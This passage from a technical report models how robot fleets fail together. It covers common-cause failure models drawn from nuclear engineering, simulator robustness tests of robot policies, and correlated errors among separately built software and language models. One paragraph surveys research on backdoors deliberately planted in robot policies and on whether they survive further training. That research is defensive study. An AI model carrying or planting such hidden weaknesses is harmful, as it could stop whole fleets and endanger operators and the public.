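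Of the 115 robot failures in the same records, 25 happened in joint events, so β is 25/115, or about 0.22. A beta-factor model would count those 25 failures as 6.25 events that each stopped four robots, although the records contain only one such event.

American nuclear risk models mostly use alpha factors or a closely related method. NUREG/CR-5485, a 1998 guide for the same regulator, explains how to calculate alpha factors. They need more data than a beta factor because the analyst has to estimate a share for every possible number of failures. This is manageable for four robots, but with 1,000 robots, almost all the shares for 2 to 1,000 failures would be estimated as zero. The model would then give a stop of 137 robots zero probability just because it had not happened yet.

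### The binomial failure rate model

William Vesely's binomial failure rate model (1977) avoids this problem by describing how shocks work. Shocks arrive at a rate μ, and each unit fails in a shock with probability p, independently of the others. The rate of shocks that stop exactly k of m units is

μ × C(m, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m − k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from m. Units can also fail on their own between shocks. Corwin Atwood later added a second type of shock that always stops every unit.

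In a small group, most shocks will not appear in the log. If p is 0.1, 66% of shocks at a four-robot depot stop no robots, and another 29% stop one robot and look like individual faults. Only 5% stop two or more, so the analyst has to infer the total number of shocks from these few.

A large fleet makes this easier. With 1,000 robots and the same p, every shock stops about 100, so an operator is unlikely to miss one. A single such shock also narrows p for that event to between about 8% and 12%, whereas a shock that stops two of four robots is compatible with any p from about 15% to 85%.

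But in a large fleet, the model makes shocks too similar. With p fixed at 0.1, 95% of shocks stop between about 81 and 119 robots, and practically none stop 300. Real storms and network faults vary much more. The usual solution is to let p differ between shocks, for example by drawing it from a beta distribution (unrelated to the beta factor). If that distribution has parameters 1 and 9, the average p is still 0.1, but about one shock in 25 stops more than 300 robots. With two shocks a year, the operator should expect a shock that large about every 12 years.

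### The Marshall-Olkin model

In *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution* (1967), Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin allowed each possible set of units to have its own shocks. For two robots, they need three rates: λ₁ and λ₂ for shocks that stop one robot, and λ₁₂ for shocks that stop both. The probability that robot 1 is still running at time s and robot 2 at time t is

exp[−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t)].

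The formula uses the later of the two times because a shared shock before then would stop at least one robot too early.

If two robots each have an average of 0.4 shocks of their own a year and share another 0.2, the probability that both run all year without a failure is exp(−1.0), or 37%. For two independent robots with the same total failure rate of 0.6 each, the probability is 30%. Shared shocks make the robots fail at the same time, so the pair has more years without any failure as well as more joint failures.

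Models based on beta factors, alpha factors or binomial shocks are special cases of Marshall and Olkin's model. The beta-factor model keeps only the shocks to single units and to the whole group. A symmetric alpha-factor model gives all sets of units of the same size the same shock rate. Without such restrictions, a fleet would have too many rates to estimate.

| Model | Numbers to estimate for 4 robots | Numbers to estimate for 1,000 robots |
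|---|---|---|
| Beta factor | 2 | 2 |
| Alpha factors | 4 | 1,000 |
| Binomial failure rate, with total shocks | 4 | 4 |
| Marshall-Olkin, without restrictions | 15 | About 10^301 |

An analyst can still use the Marshall-Olkin model for a fleet by including only the sets of robots that share a city, a software release, a server or something similar.

### Turning an ambiguous incident into counts

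All of these estimates depend on how many robots failed in each event, which is often unclear from incident reports. Nuclear analysts handle this uncertainty with an impact vector, a list that gives a weight to each number of units that might have failed.

Suppose one of the four-robot depots installs a new map. Robots 1 and 2 stop at the same crossing within a minute. Robot 3, which has already reported a low battery, stops there 90 seconds later. Robot 4 crosses at walking pace and finishes its delivery. The analyst has to decide whether robot 3's stop came from the map or the battery, and whether robot 4's slow crossing counts as a failure.

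The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes degraded units, which work noticeably less well, from units in an incipient condition, which still perform normally but have a fault that could get worse. Nuclear analysts often give a degraded unit a weight of 0.5 and an incipient one 0.1. Robot 4 was degraded, so the analyst gives it a weight of 0.5. After reading the battery log, the analyst estimates a 70% probability that the map stopped robot 3.

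Treating the two judgements as independent gives four possibilities.

| Cause of robot 3's stop | Does robot 4 count? | Weight | Events to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Yes | 0.35 | One event with four robots |
| Map | No | 0.35 | One event with three robots |
| Battery | Yes | 0.15 | One event with three robots and one single failure |
| Battery | No | 0.15 | One event with two robots and one single failure |

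Adding the weights for each number of failed robots gives 0.30 for one, 0.15 for two, 0.50 for three and 0.35 for four. The impact vector is therefore (0, 0.30, 0.15, 0.50, 0.35), where the first entry is for an event with no failures. The entries add up to 1.3 because there is a 30% chance that the incident was two separate events.

The company adds these weights to its existing counts of 90, 6, 3 and 1, for a total of 101.3 events. This one ambiguous incident raises α₄, the estimated rate of complete stops, by a third, from 0.010 to 1.35/101.3, or 0.013.

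The weighted count also hides some of the uncertainty, because the event counted as 0.35 of a complete stop either was one or was not. α₄ is about 0.020 if it was and about 0.010 if it was not. With so few large events, the analyst should calculate the result under each possibility and report the range. A precise definition of robot failure would remove some of the ambiguity. For example, if failure required a stop of at least 120 seconds, robot 4 would not count.

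### Comparing the models on 1,000 robots

A fleet of 1,000 robots has three sources of failure. Individual faults cause 365 failures a year. Partial shocks come twice a year, and each stops 10% of the robots. Total shocks come once every 50 years and stop all of them. The expected number of failures in a year is

365 + (2 × 100) + (0.02 × 1,000) = 585.

Shared causes account for 220 of the 585 failures a year, so β is about 0.38. But a beta-factor model has no partial shocks, so it counts the 220 failures as 0.22 shocks a year that each stop all 1,000 robots. It predicts a complete stop about every 4.5 years, 11 times as often as one really occurs.

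| Model | Partial stops | Total stops | Chance of a total stop in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet as described | Two a year | One in 50 years | 18% |
| Beta factor | None | One in 4.5 years | 89% |
| Binomial failure rate, partial shocks only | Two a year | Practically never | Practically 0 |
| Binomial failure rate, with total shocks | Two a year | One in 50 years | 18% |
| Alpha factors | Two a year | One in 50 years | 18% |

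Lowering β to 20/385, or about 0.05, would give the right rate of total shocks, but the model would then leave out the 200 failures a year from partial shocks. An operator that relied on the beta factor would prepare for a disaster every few years and have no plan for recovering 100 robots twice a year.

The last two rows of the table assume that the analyst already knows the rates. In practice, ten years of records would have an 82% chance of containing no total shock. The alpha factor for 1,000 robots and the binomial model's estimated rate of total shocks would then both be zero. But ten years without a total shock are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 3.3 years, so the records could not rule out the beta-factor model's figure of one every 4.5 years. The 20 or so partial stops would show that the beta-factor model was wrong, but would not give the right rate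 of total stops.

### Why a fleet is harder to model than a set of generators

Engineers still use the beta factor because it suits small groups of backup equipment. If a power station has two generators and needs only one, the engineer mainly wants to know how often both fail. Any joint failure must involve both generators, so the method leaves out no partial joint failures. It should work just as well for a fleet's backup servers, network links and generators. In the warehouse's fault tree, the 0.02 probability that the backup server does not take over is used much like a beta factor.

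For the robots themselves, the analyst needs the probability of each size of failure, which a beta factor cannot give. Other differences also affect the more detailed models.

Nuclear analysts apply these models to common-cause component groups. Another report from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines such a group as a set of components, usually similar, with a high potential for failing together. They may be similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The regulator's staff think choosing the groups is difficult enough to need revised guidance, and they warn that uncertainty in the modelling can sometimes make common-cause failure look more likely than it is. They have the same concern about shared failures in different reactor units.

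All 1,000 robots may share a manufacturer and a policy but work in very different environments. Suppose they are divided equally between five cities, and each partial shock stops half the robots in one city. Each shock then stops 100 robots, or 10% of the fleet. A model that treats all robots alike would spread those 100 stops over the five cities, about 20 in each, and so underestimate the blocked roads and the number of technicians needed in the affected city.

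The standard models also usually assume constant failure rates, which do not suit a fleet that gets new software every two weeks. If each release had a one in 500 chance of a fault that stopped every robot, 26 releases a year would produce one total shock about every 19 years. Doubling the number of releases would double the rate, even if the robots worked the same hours. For this type of shock, the model should use a probability per release.

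Finally, latent defects make it unclear what to count as one event. The 12 citations in Waymo's school-bus recall came from one software change but were spread over seven weeks. An analyst who grouped failures by defect alone would count one common-cause event, while an analyst who also required them to be close together in time might count 12 separate failures. The same records could therefore give a β close to 1 or close to 0.

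To estimate how many robots will stop at once, an analyst needs to know the time window as well as the shared defect. The usual split between individual and shared failures suits pumps, which can share a design fault but also wear out separately. It is of little use for copies of the same software, because software does not wear out.

### Grouping robots by what they share

The analyst can deal with many of these problems by modeling each shared cause with its own shocks. For each cause, the analyst specifies the rate of shocks (such as per city-year for power cuts or per release for software faults), the set of robots a shock can reach, and the probability that a shock makes a robot in that set fail. This is a Marshall-Olkin model with a manageable number of sets, combined with binomial shocks within each set.

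Each city in the five-city fleet has 200 robots and 0.4 partial shocks a year, and each partial shock stops half the robots there. Two robots in the same city stop together in a quarter of that city's partial shocks, or 0.1 times a year. Total shocks add another 0.02 times a year, so the two stop together about once every eight years. Two robots in different cities stop together only in total shocks, once every 50 years. A model that ignored cities would predict about once every 25 years for either pair.

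Robots can belong to several groups at once. A car might share its weather with others in San Francisco, its software release with half the cars in Phoenix, and its server with the whole fleet. To find how often two cars are exposed to the same shock, the analyst adds the rates of all the shocks that can reach both. NUREG/CR-5485 suggests checking whether units share a design, hardware, a function, an installation method, maintenance or an environment.

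Modeling each cause separately also makes the model easier to update. If each city has 0.4 shocks a year, 0.3 of them from network outages, and the operator adds a second network that prevents 90% of those outage shocks, the rate falls to 0.13 a year. An analyst using a single beta factor for the fleet would have to guess how much to lower it.

Nuclear engineers are also starting to account for the causes of failures. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, assess a way of building these causes into alpha factors, which is meant to make risk models more accurate. Splitting the data by cause leaves fewer events for estimating each rate. A record of 20 partial shocks is enough to estimate one rate fairly well, but not separate rates for eight causes in five cities.

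### Pooling evidence between cities

A hierarchical Bayesian model reduces this problem by letting each city borrow evidence from the others. It assumes that the cities have different shock rates but that all the rates come from one distribution. The number of shocks in city j over T_j years, y_j, follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ_j T_j. The city's rate, μ_j, follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. The estimate for the city is then

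(a + y_j) / (b + T_j).

The ratio a/b is the average rate across cities. The larger b is, the more the estimate for one city depends on the others. If a is 2 and b is five years, the average rate is 0.4 shocks a year.

| City | Years of service | Shocks | Rate from its own records | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1.0 a year | 0.70 a year |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0.2 a year | 0.30 a year |
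| C | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 a year | 0.55 a year |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 a year |

The pooled estimates for cities C and D stay fairly close to the average. City D has had no shocks, but six months is too short a time to conclude that it never will, and City C's single shock does not prove that it will have two every year. Cities A and B have enough records for their estimates to move further from the average.

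The analyst can estimate a and b from all the cities and then treat them as known, a method called empirical Bayes. A review for Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, used this method to fit a model with a separate rate for each number of failed components. Empirical Bayes is simple, but with only five cities, a and b are uncertain. A full hierarchical model gives a and b probability distributions too, so the final ranges are wider and better reflect this uncertainty.

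Pooling helps only if the groups are reasonably alike. Flood records from San Francisco would be a poor guide to Phoenix, so the model should either include rainfall or pool flood data only across cities with similar weather. Similarly, a hundred releases that made small map corrections should not make us much more confident in a release that changes the prediction software.

The rate of total shocks is hard to estimate even with pooled data. Suppose five operators pool ten years of records each, as power stations do in the nuclear databases, and find one total shock in the combined 50 years. The best estimate is one every 50 years for each operator, but the 95% range runs from about one every nine years to about one every 2,000.

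### Whether software failure can have a probability

The IEC's beta-factor method is for hardware. Nuclear engineers have long disagreed about whether a failure probability is meaningful for software, and their arguments apply directly to a robot policy.

One objection is that software does not fail at random. An ordinary program does the same thing every time it has the same inputs and internal state. In *Context in the Risk Assessment of Digital Systems* (1999), Chris Garrett and George Apostolakis argued that software fails when it meets a situation its designers did not prepare it for. On this view, a general failure rate for a program is misleading because the rate depends on how often such situations occur, and engineers should look for the situations themselves.

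Another objection is that nobody can test software for long enough to show that it is extremely reliable. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To show by testing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need at least a billion hours of tests, or more than 100,000 years on one machine. Correcting an error also changes the program, so the earlier test results may not fully apply to the new version.

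Supporters of assigning probabilities to software failures accept that programs are deterministic. For them, the probability describes uncertainty about when a program will receive inputs that expose an error. Nobody knows when a power station will produce such readings, or when a robotaxi will meet an unusual set of roadworks. In 2009, Brookhaven National Laboratory reported that an expert panel at a workshop had agreed that engineers could treat software failures probabilistically and include them in reliability models.

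Supporters also point out that leaving software out of a risk model gives it a failure probability of zero. In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a US National Research Council committee acknowledged the controversy but concluded that including software failures was better than ignoring them. It wanted analysts to test how much the results depended on the uncertain figures.

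Regulators have been cautious about relying on such estimates. The American nuclear regulator traditionally asked companies to assume that a common-cause software failure had happened in the digital systems that protect a reactor, and to show that the plant could cope. In 2023, it allowed companies to use risk estimates as part of their case. Several European regulators jointly advise extreme caution about claims that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

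For robots, supporters have the stronger case when trigger conditions are common. A fleet may pass thousands of roadworks a month, so its operator can measure how often the current release fails at them. The operator can also use weather records to estimate how often many cars will meet the same trigger together, and test whether copies of the policy then make the same mistake. This answers much of Garrett and Apostolakis's objection, because each probability is for a particular situation and not for the software in general.

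The sceptics are more convincing about a fault that has never occurred and would stop the whole fleet. Suppose an operator has installed 300 releases without such a fault. If those releases are a fair guide to the next, the probability of the fault is below about 1% per release, with 95% confidence. At 26 releases a year, the upper limit corresponds to one fleet-wide stop about every four years. To claim a much lower rate, the operator would need evidence from outside its failure log, such as proof that a trial on a few robots would catch the fault before the release reached the rest.

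## Measuring how often copies of a model fail on the same inputs

A fleet's failure log contains little data on conditions that the robots have rarely encountered. An operator can learn more by deliberately running the policy in those conditions, in a simulator or on a few real robots, and counting the failures.

Two robots running the same policy don't have to fail together. Their cameras record different scenes, so they almost never receive exactly the same input, and some policies also use random numbers to generate movements. But robots do share conditions, such as poor light or a new type of packaging, which can raise the failure probability of every robot at once.

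### From shared conditions to failure correlation

Let Z be the condition that all the robots share on a given day, and p(Z) the probability that a robot fails on such a day. Suppose that robots in the same condition fail independently of one another, so two given robots both fail with probability p(Z)². Over all days, the average of this probability is E[p(Z)²], where E stands for an average that weights each condition by how often it occurs. If the failures were independent overall, the probability would be m², where m is the average of p(Z). The difference between the two is the variance of p(Z), so the failure correlation is

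r = Var(p(Z)) / [m(1 − m)].

Suppose p(Z) is 0.0005 on 99% of days and 0.05 on the other 1%. The average, m, is 0.000995, and r is about 0.024. A fleet of 1,000 robots averages one failure every two days in ordinary conditions, but about 50 on a bad day. Bad days come three or four times a year and account for about half of all failures.

If each robot's failure probability varied independently of the others', r would be zero even with the same policy, so an analyst can't calculate r from the policy alone. For robots that share conditions only some of the time, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two robots' failure probabilities, which measures how much they rise and fall together.

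Fleets with the same r can face very different risks, so it is best to keep the full list of conditions and failure probabilities.

### Designing the test

Engineers test the policy in matched scenarios. They run it on a task in ordinary conditions, then repeat the task with the same layout and starting position but one deliberate change, such as dimmer light, a moved camera, unfamiliar objects or a reworded instruction. If the failure rate differs by more than chance would explain, the deliberate change is the likely cause.

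Each scenario needs several runs, because a single run per scenario can't distinguish a policy that always fails in the same 50 of 100 scenarios from one that fails half the time in every scenario. Both policies have a 50% failure rate overall. But if two robots running the same policy face the same randomly chosen scenario, both robots fail 50% of the time with the first policy and only 25% of the time with the second.

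Too few runs can also make failures look linked when they are not. If a policy fails 20% of the time in every scenario, r is zero. But with five runs per scenario, the observed failure rates would vary by chance, and putting them straight into the formula would give an r of about 0.2. The false correlation is 1 divided by the number of runs. To remove it, the analyst can count pairs of runs. If k out of n runs fail, the share of pairs in which both runs failed is

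k(k − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

and the analyst uses this share as the estimate of p(Z)² for that scenario.

The analyst then weights each condition by how often the fleet encounters it, using sources such as weather records and maintenance logs. The number of robots that encounter the condition at the same time also matters. A camera knocked out of place affects one robot, but a software release with the wrong camera settings could affect them all.

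A test of this kind works best for rare conditions in which failure is fairly likely. Field logs are much better for measuring failure in ordinary conditions, because 200 test runs without a failure are compatible with a failure probability as high as 1.5%, 30 times the ordinary rate in the example. Even for the bad days, 200 runs would leave a lot of uncertainty. If ten runs failed, the 95% range for p(Z) would be about 2.4% to 9%, so a bad day could stop 24 to 90 robots on average, and r could be from about 0.007 to 0.06.

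### Robustness tests on robot policies

Researchers have run similar tests to compare policies rather than to estimate joint failures. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten publicly available policies and variants on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. They made seven kinds of change, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of the policies completed.

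| Policy | No change | Camera position | Arm's starting position | Instruction wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
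| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Changes to the camera's position and the arm's starting position reduced performance the most. A wrist camera helped a lot when the main camera moved, probably because its close-up view changed little.

Rewording the instructions did less harm than most other changes, apparently because the instructions had little effect on what the robot did. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. When they told the arm to pick up a different object, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object. If a warehouse manager told a fleet of robots running such a policy to pick a new product, they might all keep picking the old one.

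Newer policies do much better on the same benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes one that completed 87.8% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, compared with 85.7% for another recent policy, π0.5. When the arm's starting position changed, the newer policy in *ΔWAM* completed 96.2% of tasks, compared with 50.3% for the best of the ten policies in 2025. Changes of camera viewpoint remained a problem. Because results differ so much between policies, an operator would need to repeat the test whenever it changed its policy.

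In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven policies on 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 types of disturbance, each at three strengths and with five random seeds. For comparison, they also ran every task and seed without a disturbance. Across all 93,800 runs, the policies completed 79% to 97% of the undisturbed runs but only 40% to 63% of the disturbed ones.

The table shows the policies' success rates with a disturbance as a percentage of their success rates without one, so 50% means that a policy completed half as many runs. The last column gives an example of how many robots could encounter the disturbance at the same time.

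| Disturbance | Average | Range across policies | Possible shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the camera image blocked | 33% | 23% to 44% | Mud or snow on many lenses |
| Errors in the measured position of the robot's hand | 39% | 29% to 51% | Wrong calibration in a software release |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2% to 69% | Dim light that makes cameras use longer exposures |
| Late commands | 48% | 42% to 59% | A slow network or an overloaded server |
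| Irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 49% | 0.4% to 72% | A badly written message to the whole fleet |

Late commands matter especially for fleets, because an overloaded server can delay every robot that depends on it. All seven policies did worse as the delay grew, and at the longest delay they kept 16% to 45% of their undisturbed success. Running several of these policies in one fleet would therefore give little protection against a slow server.

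Some success rates also dropped suddenly, which the averages don't show. With the strongest motion blur, π0.5 completed about one run in 200. TBD-VLA, which had almost the same success rate without disturbances, completed about two-thirds of its runs with the same blur.

### Why simulator results do not give field rates

An analyst could use these experiments to choose which conditions to watch for. To calculate the failure correlation of a real fleet, the analyst would also need to know how often many robots meet each condition at the same time.

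For example, π0.5 failed in 3% of undisturbed simulator runs and 99.5% of runs with the strongest blur. These failure probabilities don't depend on how often blur occurs or whether it affects the whole fleet at once, but r depends on both. If the whole fleet met such blur 1% of the time, r would be about 0.24, and if it did so 0.01% of the time, r would be about 0.003. If the blur came from individually damaged cameras, it would not link the failures at all.

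The overall scores don't help with this, because Chen and colleagues gave each type of disturbance the same weight. Ten of the 22 types affect the camera image, so these make up 45% of the overall score, however often they occur in practice. Chen and colleagues point out that a company with frequent communication delays may care about different results from one with poor visual conditions. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that test results predict a program's reliability in use only if the tests include each situation about as often as it occurs in use.

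Failure also means something different in a simulator. In LIBERO-MOR, a run fails if the arm does not complete the task within 220 steps. Many such failures would not stop a real robot or require outside help, and some could be harmless.

The LIBERO-MOR results may also exaggerate the effect of mild disturbances. TBD-VLA lost about a third of its successes with the mildest blur and hardly any more with the strongest. Averaged over all seven policies, even the least harmful disturbance, extra objects in the scene, removed more than a fifth of the successes. Something else about the disturbed runs may have lowered the scores.

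An operator could check a simulator against conditions common in the field. If the policy fails 1% of the time in simulated dim light but 4% in real dim light, the operator should not trust the simulator's figure for a power cut at night.

### Whether separately developed software fails together

An operator could run different models on different robots so that a defect in one model could not stop the whole fleet. Software engineers have studied a similar idea, N-version programming, since the 1970s. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the answer most programs give. This was expensive because each version needed its own team. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and people have begun to experiment with them.

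The method works best if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they usually won't, even if the teams never communicate. Let q(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions that teams developed separately both fail on x with probability q(x)², so over all inputs they fail together with probability

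E[q(x)²] = m² + Var(q(x)),

where m is now the average of q(x). The mathematics is the same as for robots in shared conditions. The failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in practice.

Suppose q(x) is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. Each version fails with probability 0.005, so if versions failed independently, two would fail together with probability 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, 100 times as high. Two copies of a single version would fail together with probability 0.005, so developing a second version only halves the risk of joint failure.

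In one example, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote among five versions that tend to fail on the same inputs would fail about 100 times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Adding more voters can even make the system worse if most versions fail on some inputs.

It is hard to find out how q(x) varies for ordinary software. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the necessary quantities as hard to estimate and the model as essentially conceptual. Robot policies should be easier to study, because engineers can run many of them on the same simulated scenarios. But q(x) is defined for a version chosen at random from all those that developers might produce, and the few policies on the market are not a random sample of these.

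### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

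Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable failed in about 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than others, and some never did. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed in all of those cases. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

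About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For instance, some students forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience, so the tenfold excess may not apply to other software. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that engineers should not calculate the method's benefit by assuming that the versions fail independently, not that the method was useless.

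Tests also cannot prove that versions fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

### Choosing models with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave a more hopeful answer. Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that all the versions come from the same population of possible programs. If teams deliberately use different methods, the difficult inputs for one method may be easy for the other. With failure probabilities q_A(x) and q_B(x), the two versions fail together with probability

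E[q_A(x) q_B(x)] = m_A m_B + Cov(q_A(x), q_B(x)).

If inputs that are difficult for one version tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the versions fail together less often than if their failures were independent. For example, if version A fails half the time on 1% of inputs, version B fails half the time on a different 1%, and neither fails elsewhere, they never fail on the same input.

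Two policies in LIBERO-MOR have somewhat opposite weaknesses. TBD-VLA coped much better than π0.5 with strong motion blur, but it failed in almost every run when it received no data on its joint positions. π0.5 did about as well with all of that data missing as with only some of it missing. If 1,000 robots all running π0.5 met strong blur at once, about 995 would fail. If half ran TBD-VLA instead, about 670 would fail. The mixed fleet would also be less vulnerable than an all-TBD-VLA fleet to a fault that removed the joint data.

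To find such pairs, an analyst needs to know which runs each policy failed, because separate success rates don't show how often both fail together. In the LIBERO-Plus tests with changed object layouts, OpenVLA-OFT failed 22.9% of tasks and π0 failed 29.6%. If they failed independently, both would fail on the same 6.8% of tasks, but given only these rates, the overlap could be anything from zero to 22.9%.

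*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) provides some of the missing data because it compares policies on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. In one comparison, a new policy completed 31 tasks with a changed camera that the baseline failed, and the baseline completed 28 that the new policy failed. Their scores on the changed-camera tasks were almost equal, even though their results differed on 59 of them. But each policy attempted each task only once, so some of those differences could be due to chance. The analyst would also need the number of tasks that both policies failed.

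### Correlated errors among language models

There is much more evidence for language models, which can easily be tested on the same thousands of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

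Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A group of more accurate models may therefore be less diverse than you would expect from their number.

Kim and colleagues measured how often models gave the *same* wrong answer when both were wrong, so these percentages are not failure correlations. For a fleet, it usually matters more how often both are wrong, because two robots that make different mistakes have still both failed. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, they could both be wrong on 4% of questions or on all 20%, and the agreement rate could be 60% in either case.

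Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring joint failure. They simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the best quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the employers had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the agreement was presumably justified, because some applicants were unsuitable, but the experiment shows that 20 separate choices can give little protection when the models favour the same people.

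Robot policies might show the same pattern, especially if they learn from similar data, but these results come from written answers and don't establish that they do.

### Whether weaknesses carry over between policies

Policies with the same base model could inherit the same weaknesses, but the robustness tests suggest that later design choices strongly affect how policies respond to changed conditions. OpenVLA-OFT is a modified version of OpenVLA with different training and cameras. When the lighting changed, OpenVLA completed 4% of tasks and OpenVLA-OFT completed 86%.

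Other results are consistent with a shared weakness. In LIBERO-MOR, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA failed almost every run when the instruction contained even one irrelevant clause, while the other five policies kept 60% to 73% of their undisturbed success rate. Chen and colleagues did not establish why, but they suggest examining how the policies handle the format of instructions, which words they give weight to and what their training covered.

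The evidence on deliberately planted weaknesses is also limited. The conclusion of *BadVLA* describes disruption across several tasks, robots and environments, and lists RT-2 among the policies tested, although the main experiments did not include RT-2. Those experiments show that several policies can have the same type of weakness. To show that a weakness carries over between policies, researchers would need to plant it in one and then find it in another that nobody had tampered with separately. Failure-First acknowledges that the direct evidence for this carryover comes from two systems. There is better evidence that a policy can inherit a planted weakness from the model it was trained from, although *Inject Once Survive Later* found that some weaknesses survive further training much better than others.

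A more direct test would compare pairs of policies that share a base model with pairs that do not. Researchers would run every policy several times on the same scenarios and count how often each pair failed together. They would also need to allow for differences in overall success, since two poor policies will often fail together even if their base models differ. Kim and colleagues did something similar for language models. On the larger of their two sets of models, a shared architecture raised the rate of agreement on wrong answers by about eight percentage points, a modest difference given the average rate of 42%.

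### What a mixed fleet gains

In most fleets, robots running different models would each follow their own model instead of voting on what to do. Mixing models would therefore change how many robots fail together, but it would not necessarily reduce the average number of failures.

Suppose 1,000 robots all receive the same input, and q(x) is again 0.5 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. The table compares a fleet that runs one version with a fleet split equally between two versions.

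| | One version | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per input | 5 | 5 |
| Probability that all 1,000 robots fail | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Probability that at least 500 robots fail | 0.5% | 0.75% |

The second version halves the risk of losing the whole fleet but makes a stop of at least 500 robots more likely. A hospital that needs some of its delivery robots to keep working would probably prefer the mixed fleet. One version might be safer in a city where 500 stopped cars would block the roads almost as badly as 1,000.

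A mixed fleet is also harder to test. Each model gets half the operating hours, so the operator needs twice as long to collect the same amount of evidence about it. In the earlier example, a faulty release stopped the whole fleet about every 19 years. Two models on that same schedule would double the number of releases, and a faulty one would stop half the fleet about every ten years.

If one policy is clearly more reliable in the conditions the fleet is likely to meet, the operator may do better to install it on every robot. With strong motion blur, a fleet running only TBD-VLA would have about 350 failures per 1,000 robots, compared with 670 for a mixture of TBD-VLA and π0.5. The mixture makes more sense if the operator can't predict which disturbance will come next.

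## Simulating the size and duration of a fleet failure

An analyst can use failure logs and tests to estimate how often each shared cause occurs and how likely a robot exposed to it is to fail. The harm also depends on when the robots stop, where they are and how many people are free to help. A computer simulation can combine these factors by generating many hypothetical years of fleet operation and recording the harm in each.

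### The simulation as an algorithm

1. Draw the shared causes that occur in one year, using the rate and exposure of each, such as city-years for power cuts and the number of releases for software faults.
2. Draw a time and place for each one, and find the robots it can reach.
3. Draw which of those robots fail. The failure probability should vary between events, because some storms are worse than others.
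4. Work out how long each robot stays out of service, given the remote assistants and technicians on duty.
5. Convert the stops into harm and add up the year's total.
6. Repeat for many thousands of years.
7. Sort the yearly totals from largest to smallest.

Suppose the computer draws one power cut in a year, at 5 pm on a Saturday, in a city where 150 robots are working. It draws a failure probability of 0.4 for this event, then uses that probability to draw at random whether each robot fails, and 58 do. If five technicians each need ten minutes per robot, the last robots are out of service for two hours. The 58 robots lose 61 robot-hours in total, which is also the year's total if nothing else happens.

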